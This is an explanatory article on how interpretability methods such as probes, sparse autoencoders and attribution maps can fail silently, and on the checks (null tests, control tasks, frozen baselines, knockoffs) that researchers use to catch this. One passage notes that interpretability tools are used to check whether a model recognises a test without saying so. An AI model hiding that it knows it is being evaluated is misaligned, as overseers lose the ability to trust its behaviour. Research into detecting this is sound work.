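# Detecting silent failure in interpretability methods when no ground truth exists

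## What interpretability methods report and how they can fail unnoticed

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. What the network learns is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. These numbers have no labels, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

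Interpretability methods turn a network's internal numbers into something a person can read, such as a score for some property or a map of the words that mattered. When a method is wrong, the error often shows up as messy output or a low score. Silent failures are worse because the method gives a wrong or empty result and nothing in its output or usual scores shows it. They would be simple to catch if we could check results against ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what the model really represents or computes, but nobody has that for real models.

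Most of what follows concerns three families of methods, which a single example can illustrate. Suppose a language model classifies film reviews as "positive" or "negative". It processes each review token by token (a token is a word or part of a word), and at every layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries.

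### A probe for sentiment

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who trained probes on 113 datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, followed the standard recipe. For film reviews it would run like this. Take reviews that people have already marked positive or negative, run the model on each, and save the activation x at the last token of one layer. Then fit a logistic regression, which looks for a direction w and an offset b such that

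p(positive) = σ(w·x + b)

comes out high for positive reviews and low for negative ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself stays as it was.

Users test the probe on reviews it has not seen and measure its accuracy or its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC). AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive review a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

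Sentiment is a favorable case for this method. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reported that a single direction mostly captures sentiment in a range of models. When the researchers removed that direction, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction only at commas, where the model apparently stores a summary of the preceding text.

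### A latent for "positive review"

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It rests on an idea called superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied in very small networks: a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature gets its own direction and the network tolerates some interference between them. An activation x is then a sum

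x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

in which the f's are the feature directions, m is much larger than the number of entries in x, and nearly all the a's are zero for any given input.

The SAE tries to recover this sum. Its encoder computes z = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c.

Each latent j consists of a learned direction dⱼ and an activation zⱼ that says how strongly it fires. In the classic design, training minimises the average of

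‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The squared difference is the reconstruction error, and the sum is the sparsity penalty, whose strength λ sets. Newer designs cap the number of active latents instead. Neither version has a term that measures whether the d's match the f's. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) note in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that the method relies on the assumption that a good sparse reconstruction will produce this match by itself.

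The output is a dictionary of unnamed latents, 73,728 of them in their Gemma-2-2B experiments, which another language model then names. In the pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), an explainer model sees 40 snippets of text on which a latent fires and writes a short description, such as "positive review".

Users then look at some of these numbers:

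- L0 is the average number of latents that fire on an activation. Lower means sparser.
- Explained variance is 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖², where E is the average over activations and x̄ is their mean. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the mean.
- The auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model, given only the written label, predicts where the latent fires. It may judge whole passages ("detection") or marked tokens within them ("fuzzing"). A label that names the right tokens but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.
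- Sparse probing picks the k latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative reviews and trains a probe on those alone. With k = 1, it measures how well one latent can stand in for the whole concept.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured a widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B and found an auto-interpretability score of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.72 for sparse probing with one latent. These scores are proxies, which researchers use because they cannot directly measure how well latents match features.

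### An attribution map over the words

An attribution method takes a model, one review and one output, say the score for "positive", and gives every word a share of the credit. The crudest version deletes a word and records how far the score falls. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed a more careful one, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It starts from a neutral baseline x′, such as an input of all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real input x, adding up the sensitivity of the output F to each entry on the way:

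aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The shares add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If the model scores a review at 0.9 and the baseline at 0.1, the words' shares add up to 0.8. Other attribution methods assign shares to internal components, such as single neurons, instead of words.

The usual score is a deletion test, which blanks out the words with the largest shares and measures how far the prediction drops. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted this test because a review with missing words may resemble nothing in the training data, and the prediction might drop for that reason alone. They could think of no empirical test that separated a misbehaving method from a misbehaving model or from damage to the input, so they turned to axioms like completeness. But completeness guarantees only the total of the shares, so the share given to "superb" could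 still be wrong.

### Four forms of silent failure

The simplest failure is reporting structure that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It trained probes to detect sentiment in IMDb film reviews from each layer of BERT, an older language model, and from each layer of 100 copies of BERT with randomly reset weights. Probes on every layer of the real model scored well above chance, but their scores were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer, although the later layers trended in the right direction. BERT may well represent sentiment, but an above-chance probe score isn't evidence that it does, because a network that has learned nothing scores similarly.

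A method can also miss structure. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations out of known features and found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of them, at an explained variance of about 0.71. A subtler version is feature absorption, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) measure in *SAEBench*, the standard test suite for SAEs. A latent for "starts with S" may fire on 95% of such words and skip an arbitrary 5% because a more specific latent fires on those instead. The "positive review" latent could skip praise for horror films in the same way, and a user who browsed the texts it fires on would see only correct examples. Probes can miss structure too. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a shared sentiment direction from further structure that varies with usage, which a single-direction probe would leave out.

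Methods can also report structure that is present in a model but that the model does not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that networks can encode linguistic properties that their task does not need. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. They traced which internal features fed the probe's score and which fed the model's next token, then removed each set in turn. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that fed only the probe cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 but did not change the next token for any prompt. Removing those that fed only the next token changed that token for every prompt but barely changed the probe's score.

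The separation was less clear for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed the next token in a quarter of cases. Some features also affected both the probe and the next token. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise found a subset of features that affect both the probe and the behaviour, along with many that affect only the probe. Whether a model uses a concept is therefore a matter of degree. Palit and colleagues also tested only the next token, and a concept that doesn't affect that token might still affect a later one.

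Finally, a method can find something real and give it the wrong label. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone who compared the label with that result would notice the mismatch, but their other example is harder to catch. One latent separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Punctuation was a confounder, a property that goes along with the target in the data and that a method may track instead. If somebody had labelled the latent "AI-written text", the score would have seemed to confirm the label.

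When two concepts always occur together in the data, more examples of the same kind don't help to show which one a neuron represents. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine training data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that fires on all of them might represent "doctor" or "male", and the only way to tell is to test it on a female doctor or a man who isn't a doctor.

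The forms of failure overlap. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a latent labeled "mentions of living rooms". It scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after they translated the text into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. One could say that the label was wrong, because it should have included "in English", or that the latent missed part of the concept.

### Why ground truth is missing

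Researchers can read and change every weight and activation of an open model, but they still lack ground truth because these numbers are not sorted into concepts. The film reviews have labels for the answer, positive or negative, but not for the steps that lead to it. Researchers cannot deduce the steps either, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same recordings equally well, a problem known as non-identifiability.

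This is tolerable for film reviews, since anyone can read the review. It is a bigger problem where people most want these tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points to the system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5. In these, interpretability tools are used to investigate questions such as whether a model recognises a test without saying so. No other method can check the answer, and the system cards contain mostly hedged statements about how far to trust the tools.

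### True to the data or true to the model

Even when people have labeled which words should matter, their labels may describe the task rather than the model. Suppose many film reviews contain a rating such as "9/10", and a model has learned to read the rating and ignore the prose. An attribution map that highlights "superb" would look right to readers because the word does signal a positive review, but it would be wrong about this model. The correct map would highlight "9/10", which readers would probably mistake for an error.

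Truth about the data concerns which properties go with the label in the world, while truth about the model concerns what this particular network computes. The two can differ even when the model is highly accurate. *AttributionLab* (2023) stresses that a model can score perfectly on a dataset without having learned the rule that produced the labels. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, therefore judge explanations against the model's own behaviour, including any spurious correlations it relies on.

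The choice can be implicit in a formula. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) examined Shapley values, which use a method from game theory to divide credit for a model's output among its inputs. Computing them requires filling in plausible values for the inputs left out. If these values preserve the correlations in the data, an input that the model ignores can receive credit because it is correlated with one the model uses. It receives none if they break the correlations. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. Someone whom a lending model has turned down needs to know how the model works, while a biologist looking for the causes of a disease cares about the data.

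In genomics, an attribution map can match the biology without accurately describing the model. *Position* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) tested five attribution methods on networks that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. Experiments have located many of the real binding sites, so the researchers could check the maps against the biology and, separately, against the model by deletion. For a protein called CTCF, on one of the networks, all five methods matched the biology reasonably well, with a median overlap above one half. But masking the positions ranked highest by two of the methods, DeepLIFT and the Categorical Jacobian, lowered the network's prediction only slowly, so their maps matched the biology better than they described the network. The deletion result deserves some caution, because masked DNA may be unlike the sequences the network was trained on. Zhou and colleagues also surveyed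 3,575 genomics papers that used such methods. Of these, 86% used a single method, and nearly half relied on looking at the output to see whether it made sense, which at best tests whether the output is true of the data, not of the model.

### What can stand in for ground truth

Without ground truth, researchers can use six kinds of check, each of which misses some kinds of failure. Some checks create a known answer, for instance by planting a behaviour in a model through training and testing whether the interpretability method finds it.

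| Check | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Null tests | Structure that is absent | Missed structure; unused structure; most wrong labels |
| Synthetic data with known features | Missed structure; invented structure | Unused structure, if no model computes anything from the data; any failure peculiar to real models |
| Models with planted behaviours | Missed structure; a wrong account of the planted behaviour | Failures on behaviours that nobody planted |
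| Internal diagnostics | Signs of missed structure, such as a large reconstruction error | Absent or unused structure that fits the data neatly |
| Interventions | Structure that the model does not use | Missed structure; a wrong label on something that does affect the output |
| Agreement between runs and methods | Results that depend on chance or on the choice of method | Any error that all the runs or methods share, such as a common confounder |

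## Null tests: running the method where there is nothing to find

A null test runs an interpretability method where the structure it should find is absent by construction. The method can get its score there without finding anything, so only the difference between that score and its score on the real model counts as evidence.

Researchers can remove the structure by replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers, by shuffling the labels so that "positive" and "negative" no longer match the reviews, or by randomising part of the method itself, such as the directions in an SAE's dictionary. These choices support different conclusions. If a sentiment probe does better on real labels than on shuffled ones, it has found information that correlates with sentiment, but even an untrained network might carry that information, for instance by preserving which words are in the review. If the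 probe also does better on the trained model than on randomised copies of it, training has made sentiment easier for the probe to read from the model.

### A worked example

Suppose a sentiment probe reaches an accuracy of 0.80 on a trained model. Guessing would give 0.50, so the model's training seems to account for 0.30. The researcher then re-initialises the model with random weights 20 times and trains a new probe on each copy. These probes average 0.68, so the model's training accounts for only 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12, less than half of the apparent 0.30.

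To see whether luck could explain the 0.12, the researcher counts how many of the B random copies did at least as well as the real model:

p = (1 + number of copies scoring 0.80 or more) / (B + 1)

If none of the 20 copies reached 0.80, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, because the real model would have a 1/21 chance of scoring highest if training made no difference. Twenty copies cannot give a smaller p-value, however far the real model outscores them. If one copy reached 0.80, p would rise to 2/21, or about 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

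This matters more when a researcher tests many layers, because each layer is another chance for a lucky result. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 12 layers, the threshold becomes about 0.004, and meeting it requires at least 239 random copies.

### Saliency maps from randomised networks

Null tests became well known in interpretability through work on image classifiers. A saliency map is an attribution map for an image, which gives every pixel a share of the credit for the model's answer. Researchers had many competing ways to draw these maps and often judged them by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that judging by eye can mislead. It compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines in a picture without using any model, and the output looked strikingly like some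 of the saliency maps.

The main test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, until nothing learned is left. It redraws the map after each step. A map that depends on what the network learned should change along the way. Another test trains a network on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so a method that explains how images relate to labels should produce different maps for it than for a network trained on the correct labels.

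The methods fared very differently:

- The plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed when the weights did. So did GradCAM, which works with the network's last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Both passed.
- Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on their way back through the network, gives cleaner pictures. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random, and so did those of Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Both failed.
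- Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In a photograph of a bird, one could still make out the bird after several blocks of layers had become random. But the signs of the shares were scrambled. The rank correlation between the old and new maps dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed, while the same correlation computed on absolute values stayed high.

The bird remains visible in the map because integrated gradients multiplies the network's sensitivity to each pixel by the pixel's value (minus the baseline), so the shape of the input shows through whatever the network does. Someone who saw only the map could easily mistake the output of a network trained on random labels for a genuine explanation.

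Later work found that methods can wrongly fail the test or wrongly pass it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method can fail without ignoring the model. Their simplest example is MNIST, a collection of images that each show one handwritten digit on an empty background. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, because there is nothing else to highlight. A random network also responds mostly to the digit, so the two maps should look alike whatever method produces them. Photographs in ImageNet, the large collection that Adebayo and colleagues used, often similarly show one centred object that matches the label.

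So Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where the correct map had to differ from a random network's. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two category groups. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for a random one, so it passed. The plain gradient did equally well. These demonstrations were small, and this network was right only about 77% of the time, but they show that Guided Backprop's maps depend on the model for some tasks. On the modified tasks, the test no longer gives any reason to prefer the gradient to Guided Backprop.

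A method can also pass for a bad reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, looked at how the test measures change. A common choice is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps A and B patch by patch. One of the factors in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If a method outputs pure noise, the covariance is about zero, so this factor is close to zero and the two maps count as very different. Noise therefore gets a nearly perfect score. This is awkward for the gradient in particular, because gradients in common image networks have statistics that resemble noise.

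The other problem is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If these layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, nothing above them can respond to it either, whether its weights are learned or random. A faithful map should give the grass little credit in both cases, so the maps ought to stay somewhat similar. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, even the outputs can stay similar. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, ResNet-34, and found that its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original ones.

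They also compared the randomisation test with one that blurs the regions a map ranks highest and measures how far the prediction falls. Guided Backprop did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly better than the gradient and integrated gradients on the blurring test. Blurring has its own problems, as do the deletion tests described earlier, so this result doesn't settle which method is better. But it is evidence against using the randomisation score to rank methods.

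None of the critics disputes that a map can't explain a model if it would look the same for any other model. The test can therefore expose a method whose maps don't depend on the model, provided the correct map for the task should change under randomisation, but it can't show that a map is right. Researchers still use it as evidence that maps are right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reported that its maps changed a lot under randomisation and took this as a sign that they highlight what the model really sees, although maps of pure noise would also have changed.

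### Control tasks for probes

Unlike a saliency map, a probe is itself a trained model, so a powerful enough probe can learn a task on its own as long as the activations let it tell the inputs apart. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from this learning.

They worked with ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its sentence, and with part-of-speech tagging, where the probe has to mark each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a tag drawn at random from the same 45 tags. The word kept this tag wherever it appeared. There is no rule to discover in such labels, so a probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

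selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Two kinds of probe scored almost the same on the real task but very differently on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added little accuracy on the real task but made the probe much better at memorising. On another task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the probe with a hidden layer scored slightly higher on the control (93.0%) than on the real labels (92.3%).

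Hewitt and Liang also tried to make the larger probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on part-of-speech tagging from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered tagging accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

Selectivity can change a conclusion about the model as well as about the probe. A linear probe's accuracy suggests that ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech slightly better than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the probe's selectivity is lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). One explanation is that the first layer makes words easier to identify, and knowing the word provides most of the information needed to guess its part of speech.

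*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises good objections to this control. It agrees that probes need controls but argues that random tags make an unnatural task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same tag. The ideal probe for the control ignores context and only memorises each word's tag, and it isn't obvious why a good probe for real language should be bad at memorising.

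*Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into a related difficulty. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that activations can't contain random labels, so the probe must have learned them itself. But activations usually do contain the identity of the word, which is all the control task requires. A high control score may therefore partly reflect what the model represents.

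*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be described given the activations. Memorising tens of thousands of arbitrary tags takes a long description even when the final accuracy is high, so researchers don't have to tune the probe to make it selective.

I think of the objections as being mostly about which shortcut the control should cover.

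Word identity was the obvious shortcut for part-of-speech tagging, but other tasks have different shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would lead to success. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link between activations and labels. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance, but other shortcuts that vary within a position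 still might.

### The dead salmon

Control tasks do not change the model. To find out whether training put the information there, researchers have to randomise the model too, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for doing this routinely. Its title refers to a dead salmon that seemed to respond to human emotions in a brain scan. This happened because a scan contains so many small volumes that some will match any pattern by chance, and the standard analysis in 2009 did not correct for these chance matches.

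The paper's equivalent of the salmon is a copy of BERT with entirely random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so the average retains some information about which words the sentence contains, and words like "awful" indicate sentiment.

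The appendix sets out the formal test used in the worked example above, with the same formula for p. It applies to any method that comes with a score, such as the accuracy of a probe or how closely an attribution map matches the effects of real interventions. In the paper's first version, from December 2025, the researchers ran it with 20 random copies on three probing tasks:

| What the probe reads | Model | What survives comparison with random copies |
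|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | No layer, though later layers trend upwards |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers, with much smaller effects |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | The final layers |

For the places, the researchers randomised only the transformer blocks, the layers that do the model's processing. They kept the learned embeddings, the vectors the model assigns to tokens at the start. The embeddings alone predicted location far better than chance. Had the researchers randomised these too, they would have credited the later layers with geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

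The sentiment test could easily have missed a real but moderate effect, because with 20 copies the trained model has to beat all of them to reach p < 0.05. The positive result for parts of speech can't survive a correction for testing all of BERT's layers, because 20 copies can't produce a low enough p-value. It is still believable, because the layers that passed are next to each other and earlier studies also found the best accuracy there.

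The researchers call the comparison with random networks a very low bar. The false signal in the salmon scan disappeared once neuroscientists corrected for multiple tests, but comparing with random networks doesn't resolve non-identifiability, because several incompatible explanations may all outperform the random copies. Some causal methods also produce convincing explanations of random networks, which is a problem for intervention tests.

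### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs are an obvious candidate for the same treatment, because their usual scores are only proxies. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they used five versions of the model:

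- the trained model;
- a copy with all weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals;
- the same, but with the learned embeddings kept;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that even the same word looked different each time.

The last version was the control, in which the SAE should find nothing. A language model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, and the labels were scored by fuzzing to measure auto-interpretability.

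In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the random ones overlapped at many layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Explained variance also did not clearly separate the trained model from the random ones. So an SAE on a network that has learned nothing can reconstruct activations well and produce latents with good labels.

The smallest models were an exception to this overlap, with random versions scoring noticeably lower on auto-interpretability than trained ones. In an earlier study of one-layer transformers, the scores also separated trained from random models quite well. It is uncomfortable that they separate the two least well in larger models, which people most want to understand.

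What did separate them was the variety of tokens on which a latent fires. Take the texts where a latent fires most strongly and let p_t be the share of its total activation that falls on token t. The entropy

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

is 0 if the latent fires on a single token and 3 if it fires equally on eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Their latents mostly picked out one token or a few, like a latent for the word "superb" as opposed to one for praise. Such latents are very easy to label, which helps to explain the good scores.

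Entropy is informative about quality only alongside a good auto-interpretability score. The noise control had high entropy at every layer because its latents fired on no token in particular. Even with a good score, a latent could fire on many tokens for an uninteresting reason.

Heap and colleagues themselves offer a serious reply to this, which is that the SAEs may have found real structure in the random networks. Text is sparse, since any given word or topic appears only occasionally, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. Simple algebra shows this for a single layer without nonlinearities. If the input is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z is mostly zeros, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the same sparse z for an SAE to find. In toy experiments, small random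 networks even seemed to make some inputs sparser. For instance, a standard set of word vectors became easier for an SAE to compress after passing through one.

On this view, the random network still contained something to find. Randomising the weights removes whatever the model learned but not the structure of its input, so a latent for "superb" in a random network is a true finding about the activations. It becomes a silent failure when someone presents it as evidence of what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, without ruling out that they do.

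### Frozen dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues avoided this difficulty by keeping the trained model and randomising the SAE. If learning the right directions is what gives an SAE its good scores, an SAE that can't learn them should do much worse. They built three such baselines and trained each on the same data as a normal SAE:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions dⱼ stay at their random starting values. The SAE can learn only when to use each one.
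- **Frozen encoder.** The directions that decide when a latent fires stay random. The SAE learns thresholds and what to write into the reconstruction.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or more, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from watching a normal SAE during training. After 5% of the training steps, its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions had barely moved from where they started.

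The researchers then compared the baselines with fully trained SAEs on the usual scores, including one for causal editing. In a model that places Paris in France, this test swaps some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

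On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the best baseline scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability against 0.90 for the full SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The baselines' labels were not obviously worse either. One baseline latent was described as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which someone looking for sentiment could have taken for a real finding.

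However, these pairs use the best baseline for each score, and no single baseline did that well on every score. The table gives the individual results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, with an average of 160 active latents.

| SAE | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12: explained variance | Probing | Editing | Llama-3-8B, layer 16: explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
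| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The probing result is the most damaging. The full SAE on Gemma scored 0.22 above the 0.50 expected from guessing, and the one with entirely random directions scored 0.19 above it. That leaves 0.03 attributable to the learned directions, which is about the size of the variation between training runs. The random directions probably score this well because the test uses the best of 73,728 latents, and in a dictionary that large, some latent will line up fairly well with almost any concept by chance. When the test used five latents instead of one, the full SAE's lead grew to about 0.05.

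The editing result needs more care because the score averages two parts. An edit that changed nothing would get 0 for the target fact and 1 for the others, or 0.5 overall. Every SAE tested on Llama scored between 0.48 and 0.54, whatever its design, so a tie there might only mean that the edits hardly worked with any of them. On Gemma, where editing did work, the fully frozen decoder was far behind (0.55 against 0.72), but the soft-frozen one kept up.

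How much the soft-frozen decoder shows depends on how random it is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance of any latent starting with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature, which it would need in order to line up with that feature. But a soft-frozen latent can still learn quite a lot, because a direction that can turn by 37 degrees can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to it. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When the researchers tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the reachable similarity to about 0.3, editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and probing from 0.66 to 0.64. The scores held up well, but the latents could still learn somewhat.

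Full SAEs were significantly better than the baselines on explained variance in all 30 comparisons across both models, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each SAE had only three training runs, so some of the differences that weren't significant may also be real.

The experiment is strong evidence about the scores but much weaker evidence about the SAEs. An auto-interpretability score of 0.90 doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's features if a mostly random dictionary gets 0.87. Still, the trained dictionary may well hold more of the model's real features, and the scores may be too coarse to reflect the difference. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also train the three baselines and report the gap on each score separately.

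### Knockoffs and the share of false discoveries

Frozen baselines test a dictionary as a whole, but users usually want to know about particular latents. If someone tests 32,768 latents for a link to sentiment and accepts every one with p < 0.05, about 1,600 will pass by chance even if none is related to sentiment. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical technique that gives every latent its own null.

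A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but it carries no information about the label beyond what the real latents already contain. The researcher fits one logistic regression to predict sentiment from all the latents and all their knockoffs together, and then computes for each latent j

Wⱼ = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

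If a latent has no connection with sentiment, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative W's is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are flukes. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below q, the method accepts all latents with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold at which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

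Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews and q = 0.1. The method accepted 129 latents, which is possible only if at most 11 of the 512 had a W below −t.

The guarantee is that about 13 or fewer of the 129 should be false on average over repetitions, but this particular list could contain more. It also depends on the knockoffs being good imitations. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents followed a joint normal distribution, which poorly describes numbers that are mostly exactly zero. If the imitation is bad, a latent can beat its knockoff for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

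The paper treats the other 383 latents as noise or spurious correlation, which goes too far. The method limits false discoveries but not misses. It also tends to reject a latent whose information is already available from others, so if two latents track praise, one or both may be rejected. And it left out more than 32,000 less active latents, some of which may respond to sentiment in rare cases.

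Even a correct discovery shows only that a latent is associated with the label. The latent that seemed to recognise ChatGPT's writing, but actually fired on punctuation, would probably pass a knockoff test easily, because punctuation correlated with the label in that dataset. It would also beat shuffled labels for the same reason.

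## Synthetic data with known features, and what it shows about quality scores

An SAE could pass every null test and still miss most of what a model represents. To measure what a method misses, researchers need a system whose features they already know, and the surest way to get one is to build it.

### A microprocessor as a test subject

Neuroscientists have no ground truth for the brain either. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard tools of brain research to a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which was used in early home computers such as the Apple I. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

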